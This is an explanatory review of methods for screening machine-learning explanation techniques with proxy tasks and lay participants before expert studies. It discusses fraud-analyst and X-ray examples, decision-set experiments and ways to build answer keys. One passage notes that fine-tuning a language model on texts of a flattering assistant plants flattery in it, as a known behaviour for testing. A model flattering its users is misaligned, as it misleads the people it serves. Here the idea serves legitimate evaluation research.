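# Screening explanation methods with proxy tasks and lay participants before expert studies

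## What is being tested, and why not on experts at once

An explanation method produces information about why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or about what the model relies on in general. Researchers develop these methods for doctors, loan officers, fraud analysts and the engineers who maintain models, and they expect explanations to help these people work better. For instance, an explanation might help a doctor notice that a classifier has misread a scan. The direct way to check is to give explanations to working professionals and measure how well they do, but this takes a long time, professionals are scarce, and there are many methods to test. Researchers therefore often screen the methods first. They recruit participants with no training in the field, give them a simpler task whose right answers the researchers know, and take only the methods that do well to the professionals.

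### A card payment and its explanation

Suppose a shopper buys headphones online with a credit card. Before the order ships, a model (here, a program that has learned from past payments what fraud tends to look like) gives the purchase a fraud score. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant whose scores run from 0 to 1000. The merchant's system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1 percent of all payments) and rejects those above 617 (3.2 percent). A fraud analyst reviews the rest. The analyst sees the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague.

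The analyst sees a score, such as 570, but not the reason for it. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, too many to read in the minute or so that a case takes. An explanation method adds a short panel showing the six details of the payment that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a weight for its influence on the output. In an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and the weights form a heatmap. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried three feature attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. All three produce the same sort of panel, but they calculate the weights differently and may pick different details for the same payment, so the merchant's choice of method can change what the analyst sees.

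An explanation can also be example-based, showing the analyst earlier payments that resemble this one or that shaped the model's score for it. A concept-based explanation describes what happens inside the model using ideas a person would recognise, such as "first order to a new address". A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have changed the output. For example, the score would have fallen below 500 if the shipping address had matched the billing address. A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, as a large language model does when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

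Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found concept-based explanations in 31 percent of the explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and feature attribution in 18 percent. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 24 used feature attribution.

An explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may describe the model correctly and still help no one. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, stress that people cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. If it looks unreasonable, the model may have learned nonsense, or the explanation method may have misreported sound reasoning. Even a correct explanation may not help, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual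 that is true of the model but useless because it recommends a change of age. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers need people performing a task and a ground truth, the known right answer against which they score each participant's answer. For the card payment, the ground truth is whether the payment was fraudulent. In other studies it is a fact about the model, such as whether it relies on the buyer's postcode.

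### Three levels of evaluation

The literature still sorts such tests by a division that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed.

Application-grounded evaluation uses expert studies, in which professionals do their job, or something close to it, with the explanation available. The job itself is the final task. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened or partial version of the task as long as experts perform it. They also suggest a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

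Human-grounded evaluation replaces the final task with a simpler proxy task. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that the simplified experiment "maintain the essence of the target application". Lay participants, people without expertise in the field, can perform the proxy task, so researchers can recruit from a larger pool and avoid paying specialists. Researchers also have more control over a simplified task. To study which explanations people can absorb under severe time pressure, for example, they can build an abstract task and hold its complexity fixed, which they could not do in a hospital ward or a fraud department.

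Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as its length or how much deleting its top-ranked features changes the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate for classes of model already vetted in human experiments, but they also allowed it for methods too immature to test on people.

The value of a proxy task for screening depends mostly on whether it keeps the "essence" of the real task. For example, the card payment could be cut down to five fields, and lay participants could guess the model's score from the red and green panel. This would keep the input and the explanation but remove the analyst's actual problem, which is deciding whether to accept the score or overrule it. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered no test for when a task has been simplified too much, and listed the factors that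 matter as an open problem.

### What an expert study costs

Amarasinghe and colleagues needed seven study arms to test three explanation methods with three professional analysts. In one arm the analysts saw only the payment data. In another they also saw the fraud score but no explanation, which was the baseline for the explanations. Each explanation method had its own arm. The remaining two arms used placebo explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the timestamp, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its presence. At 500 payments per arm, this made 3,500 reviews. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested the same methods with the same analysts, using 200 payments in each of two arms without explanations and 300 in each of three arms with them, for a total of 1,300 reviews.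 Together the two studies used about 4,800 reviews, and their conclusions differed.

Having only three analysts also weakened the study's design. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not assign different analysts to different arms, so they randomised the payments instead and ran the arms one after another. Among the explanations, they tested TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. They suspected that the analysts had got better at ignoring explanations by then, which makes the explanations harder to compare. A study with several hundred lay participants could have assigned each person to one arm.

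Medicine shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, all with participants who had relevant knowledge, so its sample sizes show how many suitable people researchers manage to recruit. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, but 51 percent of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Only four of the 82 explicitly compared several explanation methods, which is unsurprising with samples this small. If sixteen doctors each see one of four methods, four doctors see each method, and only a very large difference between methods would stand out from the differences between doctors.

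The 34 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 40 distinct methods, 16 of them feature attributions. Testing all 40 with 500 reviews each would take 20,000 reviews, even with only one setting per method. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that researchers test a few methods, usually with default settings and often because the methods are popular. Practitioners choose in much the same way. In the survey, 52.9 percent gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 47.1 percent gave popularity, and 29.4 percent cited rigorous research.

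Research on people commonly needs approval from an ethics board, whether the participants are experts or lay people, and only tests without people avoid this requirement. Doshi-Velez and Kim count such approvals among the burdens of any human experiment, even a simple one.

### The staged workflow

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, described a procedure that their group at Carnegie Mellon University uses to ration expert time. Its skeleton goes back to a preprint by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The researcher first defines a concrete use case, if necessary together with people who know the field. Then comes the choice of methods, which should include baselines that are not explanations at all. Finally the researcher compares the methods with the baselines, and may do so in stages that run from cheap and noisy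 to expensive and specific:

1. Computed measures of the explanation, with no participants and no particular task.
2. Simulated users, programs that receive the information a participant would see and learn to give the right answer. If even a trained program cannot find the answer there, the information is probably not much use for the task.
3. Lay participants on a proxy task.
4. Real users on the final task.

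Three of the stages come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal, and the Carnegie Mellon group added the simulated users. Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly wanted human experiments to show that a measure was worth computing before anyone relied on it. Here the computed measures come first, as a rough filter.

The group did not always use every stage. For card fraud, it had real transactions and access to analysts, so it went directly to the expert study and found that none of the three methods improved on the fraud score alone. Chen and Talwalkar say this study was awkward to organise because the analysts had to take time out of their daily work. For a second project, on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers, the group started with a proxy task, designed with Nihar Shah, a specialist in peer review. Participants matched documents with the help of highlighted passages.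 Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, yet they made worse decisions than participants without any. The group also tested a purpose-built method that highlights passages the two documents have in common, but does not explain a model. These highlights did improve decisions, so the group planned to take the method on to more realistic trials.

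### How often anyone tests on people

Most papers on explanation methods never reach the third stage. In the newest count, Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77 percent proposed a new method and 11 percent included a user study. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and the team checked only 25 of its answers, 22 of which agreed with a human reading. The count also excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

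Nauta and colleagues had earlier read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22 percent reported a user study, and the share stayed near 20 percent from year to year. Domain experts took part in 23 percent of those studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples. The share of papers with user studies is about half as large in the later count, but this may not reflect a decline, because the two counts cover different conferences and the later one includes much work on the internals of models, where a user study is often irrelevant.

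Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainability in the Scopus database and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7 percent. But they looked for evaluations only in the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase like "user evaluation" or "human experiment". A paper whose abstract said that forty radiologists were recruited, but used no such phrase, could easily be missed. The 0.7 percent is best taken as a lower bound, probably far below the true share.

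Suh and colleagues found that 109 of 237 relevant papers with such a phrase up front contained no human evaluation. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not state how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. These questions have no ground truth, so the answers cannot show that anyone performed a task better.

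### What a cheap result has to predict

Screening depends on transfer, the extent to which a result on the proxy task holds on the final task. The size of the gain can differ between groups, as long as the methods that work better for lay participants also tend to work better for experts. For example, a proxy task can still be useful if an explanation raises lay participants' accuracy by twenty points and analysts' by only three. Screening can mislead when the ranking of methods changes or when experts gain nothing.

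If the screen passes a useless method, an expert study is wasted, but its results expose the mistake. Wrongly rejecting a useful method goes unnoticed because the method never reaches an expert study.

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined grounding this in a large matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and, in each cell, how well people perform that task with that method. With enough cells filled, researchers could predict which methods suit a new task from its similarity to earlier ones. They conceded that each cell would need an evaluation in a real application, which is the expense that screening is meant to avoid. They hoped that cheaper studies on simulated tasks could test ideas about what makes tasks similar.

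Researchers disagree about how far cheap studies can be trusted. Amarasinghe and colleagues hold that performance on a proxy task does not predict performance on the real one. Chen and colleagues report that simulated users identified the explanations that helped people, though on tasks such as predicting a model's output, which few people do in their jobs. A researcher with forty methods to test and only three analysts needs to know when the result of a cheap study predicts that of an expensive one, and neither position answers that question.

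## Deriving the proxy task from the final task

Lay participants can do well on a simplified task for reasons unrelated to the final task it stands for. To guard against this, the researcher starts by describing the final task, then finds the part of it that an explanation could change, and simplifies only the rest.

### Describing the job

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define a decision task by a state of the world that the person does not know when deciding, a prior probability for each state, a set of possible actions, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. The researcher then adds the information the person sees before acting. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The unknown state is whether the patient has the disease, and the information is a chest radiograph, a model's risk score and an explanation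 of the score. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Not ordering one scores a constant ε, between 0 and 1, in both cases.

The value of ε reflects the harm of an error. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy is worth p on average, so the doctor should order one whenever p exceeds ε. With ε at 0.2, a patient with a 30 percent chance of disease should have the biopsy. Suppose a researcher turns this into a lay task and pays the same amount for every correct answer to the question "Is the disease present?" A participant who also puts the chance at 30 percent should answer no. An explanation that raised the estimate from 15 to 30 percent would change the doctor's decision but not the participant's answer.

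Participants also have to know how the researcher will score them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 studies had given participants in at least one arm enough information to work out the best decision. Participants who do not know the scoring rule have to guess it, and their guesses differ. Hullman and colleagues also warn against scoring decisions by how they happen to turn out. Taking an umbrella when the forecast is for likely rain is a good decision even if the day stays dry.

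This format for describing a task leaves out how much time people have and what they already know. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed four further features of a task and hypothesized that tasks with similar features need similar explanations.

One feature of the final task is whether its question is global or local. A scientist who wants to know what patterns a model has found in galaxy formation is asking about the model in general, while a rejected loan applicant is asking about one decision. An explanation that answers the wrong kind of question is useless, however accurate it is. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan officer who has to check whether a model used gender in one particular case. Learning that the model rarely uses gender does not help the officer.

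The proxy task should also match the final task in what is missing from the problem the model was built to solve, and how much. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations when that problem leaves out something they care about. One engineer checking a self-driving car may have a list of situations in which it could leave the road, while another wants to know that it drives safely in cities and has no such list. The researcher can tell participants what to look for in a proxy for the first engineer's task, but doing so in a proxy for the second's would do the hardest part of the job for them.

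The remaining two are time and expertise. A nurse at a bedside has seconds to read an explanation, while a scientist with a large dataset may have days. Experts also group information in ways that lay people do not. A clinician knows that autism and ADHD are both developmental conditions, so she may treat two entries on a screen as one. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger explanation if it confirms facts they know. If so, a lay study could favour short explanations that experts would find too brief.

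### What the explanation could change

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who sees the model's whole input and knows how inputs relate to outcomes. The explanation is computed from the input and the model's output, so it adds no information about the case. It can only help real people notice information they would otherwise have missed, and the researcher needs to say what that information is. The proof applies less well when the question is about the model itself. A method like LIME alters the input many times and records how the output changes, which yields information about the model that nobody could get from a single input and output.

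Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use the same framework to calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by looking at each case than by taking the same action every time. For the biopsy decision, using hospital records and radiographs and setting ε at 0.5, Guo and colleagues estimate the difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best fixed action's score. If the difference were close to zero, no explanation could improve decisions much. This check is just as useful for a proxy task, because a researcher can easily ruin one by choosing test cases that nearly all have the same answer.

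An explanation cannot change how little time the fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues have, or the fact that approving a fraud loses the merchant money and declining an honest customer loses a sale. It could change which details the analysts check and whether they believe the score. The proxy task therefore needs scores that are sometimes wrong, enough detail for an attentive person to spot the errors, and too little time to check everything. It can use invented goods and currency. It should also keep the option to pass a payment to a senior colleague, because an explanation might make analysts more confident and so reduce the number of payments they pass on, and a task that only let participants approve or decline would miss that effect.

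Simplifying the input can also remove the differences between the methods. Suppose one method displays the six most influential of fifty details and another displays all fifty. If the proxy task has only five details, both methods display all five, and the study can no longer compare them on length. Doshi-Velez and Kim list features of an explanation that might matter here, including the form of its basic units (raw measurements, named concepts or whole examples), how many there are, whether they build on one another, how they combine (for instance by addition), and whether the explanation expresses uncertainty. If the methods differ in one of these, the proxy task has to preserve that difference.

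### Forms of proxy task

Most proxy tasks take one of six forms. In the table, x is an input, f(x) is the model's output for it, d is a change to the input and k is a single feature.

| Task form | What the participant sees | What the participant answers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two explanations | Which one is better | No right answer; count how often people choose each method |
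| Forward simulation | x and an explanation | What the model's output will be | Right if the answer equals f(x) |
| Counterfactual simulation | x, f(x), an explanation and a change d | Whether the output will fall, or else rise or stay the same | "Rise or stay the same" is right if f(x + d) ≥ f(x); otherwise "fall" is right |
| Verification | x, an explanation and a proposed output | Whether the proposed output fits the input and the explanation | "Yes" is right if it fits |
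| Forbidden feature | x, f(x), an explanation and the name of k | Whether k influenced the output | "Yes" is right if f(x) differs from the output without k |
| Bias discovery | Several inputs with their outputs and explanations | Which attributes the model relies on | Compare the answer with the attributes the model does rely on; count misses and false alarms |

Doshi-Velez and Kim described forced choice as a quantitative version of checking whether an explanation looks reasonable. *From outputs to insights*, a survey of explanations for text classifiers, describes how Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used forced choice to find out which explanations people thought more understandable. Like a customer's choice between two products, the task has no wrong answer, so it does not resemble any job in which a person can be wrong.

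Forward simulation resembles the work of someone who has to anticipate an automated system, such as a broker judging whether a bank's model will accept an application. A fraud analyst already sees the model's score, so has no reason to predict it. A participant's answer counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong, so a good result shows that people can follow the model but doesn't show whether they would notice its errors. If the explanation gives faithful feature weights, participants can also approximate the output by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, without understanding anything about the model.

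Researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for several questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what someone would have to change to obtain a desired output, which is the rejected loan applicant's problem. Nofshin and colleagues alter one randomly chosen feature by a fixed amount and ask only about the direction of the change in output, as in the table. This leaves out the applicant's search for a useful change. Their scoring rule also works poorly for a model that outputs only yes or no. Small changes usually leave such a model's output unchanged, so a participant who always says "rise or stay the same" will score well.

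Verification suits a salesperson checking that a recommended product fits a customer's stated preferences, but not a doctor who doubts the rule behind a prescription, because a prescription can follow perfectly from a bad rule. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, call verification tasks intrinsic because people need only the information in front of them. Extrinsic tasks, such as noticing when a model is about to make a mistake, also require knowledge of the world. They say extrinsic tasks are what ultimately matters, but are harder to study because participants have to start with similar knowledge.

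The forbidden-feature task resembles compliance work, where an employee knows which protected attribute to look for and has to determine whether a model used it in a given case. In bias discovery, participants aren't told which attribute to look for, so the task is closer to vetting a new model before use. Its scoring has to include false alarms, because a participant who ticked every attribute would never miss a bias. Nofshin and colleagues print the forbidden-feature formula with an equals sign, which would reverse the answers, so the version in the table follows their description instead.

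One model may need several proxy tasks. Nofshin and colleagues contrast an applicant who wants to reverse a refusal with an employee who checks whether the same model uses illegal attributes. The applicant may do best with only the two or three most influential factors. The employee needs every factor, however small, because an explanation that left out a minor use of gender for brevity would omit what the employee is checking for.

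### An illustration: the mark on the X-ray

Suppose a hospital is considering a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the training data, the sickest patients often had their X-rays taken on a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of the image, and the classifier may have learned to rely on the mark. A radiologist has an hour to review twenty X-rays, each with the classifier's output and a heatmap. She can accept the classifier, reject it or ask for more tests. If she accepts a classifier that depends on the mark, it will miss pneumonia in patients scanned on other machines, but rejecting a sound one would deprive the hospital of a useful tool.

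Without heatmaps, she would see a classifier that is usually right, because the mark and the disease usually occur together. The heatmaps could draw her attention to the corner. Her question is global, and nobody has told her about the mark, so the matching form is bias discovery.

For the lay version, researchers invent two plants, the dova and the kirn, which differ in leaf shape. Most pictures of dovas have a small stamp in the corner. The researchers train one classifier that relies on the stamp and another that relies on the leaves, and confirm that each does. Participants learn to tell the plants apart, then look at twenty pictures with one classifier's outputs and heatmaps. They tick which of five attributes they think the classifier relies on: leaf shape, leaf colour, stem, background and stamp.

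| Part of the job | Radiologist | Lay participant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the classifier rely on in general? | The same | Kept |
| Misleading cue | Small, in the corner, usually present with the disease | Small, in the corner, usually present with the dova | Kept |
| Warning about the cue | None | None, but the stamp is on the list | Partly kept |
| Objects | Lungs | Invented plants | Changed |
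| Action | Accept, reject or ask for tests | Tick attributes | Changed |
| Time | An hour | Fifteen minutes | Changed |
| Cost of error | Missed pneumonia or a lost tool | A smaller payment | Changed |
| Knowledge of disease and of hospital equipment | Years of training | A short lesson on leaves | Lost |
| Responsibility for patients | Present | Absent | Lost |

The study includes the classifier that relies on the leaves because a radiologist can either trust a flawed classifier or reject a sound one. If every classifier relied on the stamp, participants could learn to tick "stamp" without looking, and an explanation method that made people suspicious of every classifier would appear to work.

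Forward simulation would have been a poor choice here. Suppose the stamp and the leaves point to the same class in eighteen of the twenty pictures. A participant who wrongly believes that the classifier looks at the leaves will still predict eighteen outputs correctly. Only the other two pictures can distinguish this participant from one who has noticed that the classifier uses the stamp.

How much the lost medical knowledge matters depends on the cue. Anyone can see that a printed mark is not part of a lung, so the lay task probably preserves most of the difficulty. But a chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat some lung conditions, so a classifier that relies on it is detecting the treatment. A lay participant would find a heatmap that highlights the drain sensible, while a radiologist would be suspicious of it. To include this problem in the plant version, the researchers would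 have to teach participants that gardeners tie a certain ribbon to a dova only after identifying it. Medical knowledge can also mislead a radiologist, who may see a faint shadow under a badly placed highlight and conclude that the highlight is justified. The invented plants cannot reproduce this effect.

Lay people can also work with real X-rays. In *GANterfactual*, medical non-experts saw twelve images and predicted whether a classifier would label each as pneumonia. They did significantly better after seeing counterfactual images, altered X-rays that showed what would change the classifier's output, than after seeing heatmaps from LIME or LRP, another feature attribution method. The classifier's output depended on how cloudy certain areas of the lung were. The heatmaps highlighted these areas whether they were cloudy or clear, so participants learned which areas mattered but not how their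 cloudiness affected the output. For someone searching for a scanner mark, the location alone might be enough, and the heatmaps might do much better. The result therefore supports using counterfactual images to predict outputs, but it is little evidence about which method the radiologist in the example should have.

### The decision-set experiments

Choosing the wrong task form would matter less if results held across forms. A group based mainly at Harvard tested whether they do, in two rounds of experiments with decision sets. A decision set is a list of rules, each with a condition and an outcome. For example, a rule might be to serve dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The researchers wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out the preferences of various aliens. Using aliens meant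 that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Half the experiments were about recipes and half about medicines, with the same logical structure but different words.

Narayanan and colleagues used only verification. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the 452 who passed the practice questions and kept to a time limit. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added forward simulation and a counterfactual task, in which participants judged whether an alien's satisfaction with a recommendation would change if one observation changed. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. Each participant did all the tasks but saw only one type of complexity, in one domain. The group published the same experiments again as a conference paper, *Human Evaluation of Models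 Built for Interpretability* (2019).

Both rounds varied length, from two to ten rules with two or five terms in each outcome. They also varied the number of new concepts, from one to five, and how often the relevant conditions recurred in the rules. The rules either defined a concept on a separate line, for instance "windy" for "checking the news or coughing", or spelled it out wherever it was needed. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the effects appeared mostly in response times. The table gives the estimated change in seconds for participants who answered correctly.

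| Change to the rules | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of defined separately | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

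The effects of new concepts and of defining them separately were statistically significant in both rounds and both domains. The researchers had expected separate definitions to save time, but participants took longer with them. In 2019 the two effects of length were significant only for medicines. (Both publications report this for recipes in the text, but for medicines in the tables.) Repetition had a significant effect for recipes in 2018, but no significant effect in 2019.

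Lage and colleagues concluded that new concepts slow people down most, followed by length and then repetition. The 2018 results only partly agree. Going from two rules to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds in 2019, but 26 to 30 seconds in 2018. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds in 2019 and between 18 and 34 in 2018. Length therefore mattered about as much as new concepts in 2018. Only repetition's low rank is reasonably consistent across the two years.

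The two domains appear to agree well. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain in 2019, 19 pointed clearly in the same direction in both. These included all eight effects of complexity; the other 13 effects were differences between task forms. But the domains differed only in vocabulary and in how serious the imagined consequences were, and participants needed no medical knowledge to treat the aliens in the medical domain. The result suggests that changing the cover story does little harm, which is useful to someone replacing a task about lungs with one about plants, but it does not show that a result from the recipe domain would hold in a real clinic.

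Lage and colleagues also report that complexity had consistent effects across tasks, and suggest that researchers could save money by using forward simulation in place of harder tasks. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and in the experiments on length the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. The evidence for consistency is weaker than the evidence for these differences, because it rests on the similar shapes of the plotted results. The statistical models included task and complexity separately, with no interaction term, so they could not test whether complexity mattered more in one task than in another.

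The tasks may also have agreed because they all involved forward simulation. Lage and colleagues think that participants in the verification and counterfactual tasks probably worked out the model's output before answering the question, so anything that slowed this step would slow every task. The rules were the complete and correct logic of the supposed system, so no participant saw an explanation that was wrong or incomplete. Real explanation methods differ in how correct and complete their explanations are.

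Where explanations differ in content, the best one seems to depend on the task. Nofshin and colleagues tested feature attributions built to have particular properties, first with simulated users and then with real people. Reproducing the model's behaviour accurately mattered most for forward simulation and forbidden features, while giving similar explanations for similar inputs mattered more for counterfactual simulation. Lage's earlier paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, also reports trends towards different measures of interpretability on different datasets, and takes this as a sign that different tasks favour different measures.

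The two sets of findings are compatible. A long or convoluted explanation is slow to read whatever the reader wants from it, so forward simulation is a reasonable proxy task for deciding how many rules to display. But LIME and counterfactual images give people different information, so a researcher choosing between them needs a proxy task that requires the same information as the final task.

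## Making the right answer known

Every proxy task except forced choice needs an answer key, which contains facts about either the case or the model. Researchers obtain the two kinds in different ways, and scoring one as if it were the other gives misleading results.

### Truth about the case and truth about the model

Suppose a portable scanner has printed its mark on the X-ray of a healthy patient, and the classifier labels the X-ray as pneumonia because of the mark. A doctor could confirm with further tests that the patient is healthy, but no medical test could confirm that the classifier relied on the mark.

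If researchers scored heatmaps by their agreement with medical knowledge, a heatmap here that highlighted the lungs would score better than one that correctly showed the classifier relying on the mark. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found a similar conflict in a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. According to their explanation method, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade was important to the model's predictions of grade 1. This explanation was wrong by the standard of medical knowledge, but it fits the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

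The opposite mistake is to assume that participants who get the case right understand the model. If a classifier is right about nine X-rays in ten, a participant who copies every output scores 90 percent and may have learned nothing about how it works. A participant who correctly identifies the mark still does not know whether the patient is ill. A fraud analyst's final task is to judge the case correctly, while an engineer who vets a model needs to be right about how the model works.

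### Three ways to know what a model relies on

Facts about the case usually come from records or specialists, but facts about a trained network are harder to get because nobody writes down what the network relies on.

The surest way to know everything a model relies on is to define the model by hand. The Harvard group did this with its rules about aliens, and researchers who work with simulated users often write simple functions for the same purpose. But hand-written rules are a poor imitation of trained networks, which can rely on many things at once and on some of them only occasionally.

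Researchers can also plant a feature in the training data, like the stamp on the pictures of dovas, and train an ordinary network on that data. They can plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. If the texts show an assistant flattering its users, the model will probably start to flatter too. In both cases researchers know what they put into the training, but they still have to check what the model learned.

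### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues, who had developed the concept-based explanation method TCAV, ran an early experiment that shows why the check matters. In TCAV, the user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from random ones. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class.

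To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. At 0 percent noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". At 30 percent, a random word replaced the right caption in three pictures out of ten. They tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on captions should do badly.

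For cabs, all the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the captions in training had always been right. For cucumbers, the relative reliance varied from network to network. A researcher who assumed that a network must use a perfectly reliable caption would have had the wrong answer key for cabs. Kim and colleagues call their own key approximate. The test without captions gives an overall result for each class but does not show what determined the output for a particular picture.

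TCAV scores closely followed this key. To find out what people learned from heatmaps, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker was assigned one network, trained with either 0 or 100 percent noise, and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two feature attribution methods. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers put the two in the right order 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have done better with TCAV.

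### Changing one attribute at a time

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) made a more precise check possible with Two4Two, a program that generates pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved towards the middle of the body in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. On a scale of leg position from 0 to 1, an animal below 0.48 is always a Peeky, one above 0.52 is always a Stretchy, and one in between is equally likely to be either.

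This narrow overlap makes other cues useful to a network. Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies in the overlap more often red and Peekies more often blue, with the colour difference fading as the legs became clearer. They also gave animals with clearly inward legs mostly cubic blocks and those with clearly outward legs mostly round ones, but mixed the shapes evenly in the overlap. Block shape therefore correlates with the class but adds no information beyond what the legs provide. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

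The program can draw the same animal twice with only one attribute changed, so any difference in the network's output must come from that attribute. The output is a logit, a number whose sign determines the class and whose size expresses certainty. Sixt and colleagues measured how often the predicted class flipped and the median size of the change in the logit. They also fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute. R² is the share of the variation in logit changes that the line explains. It is close to 1 if changing the attribute shifts the logit consistently in one direction and close to 0 if the direction is random.

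| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |

The check confirms that the network used both planted cues, but the evidence for shape is less clear. Changing the animal's shape flipped barely more predictions than bending the animal, and moved the logit less than bending or rotating it. Only R² clearly separates shape from the attributes that Sixt and colleagues counted as irrelevant. Their answer key therefore depends on defining "relevant" as pushing the output in a consistent direction. A participant who noticed that rotating an animal sometimes changes the predicted class would be right about the network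 but still lose a point. A straight-line fit would also miss an attribute that raised the output at both ends of its range and lowered it in the middle.

### The grid and the two explanation methods

Sixt and colleagues then tested whether people could find the relevant attributes. Their baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". Participants rated leg position, animal colour, block shape, background and posture as relevant or irrelevant, and explained each answer in writing. They came from Prolific, an online platform, and all had an academic degree. They earned an extra 40 pence for each correct answer.

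In the first study, Sixt and colleagues had 50 people use the grid alone to see whether it left room for improvement. They excluded seven whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding. Of the other 43 people, 86 percent recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49 percent recognised that colour did.

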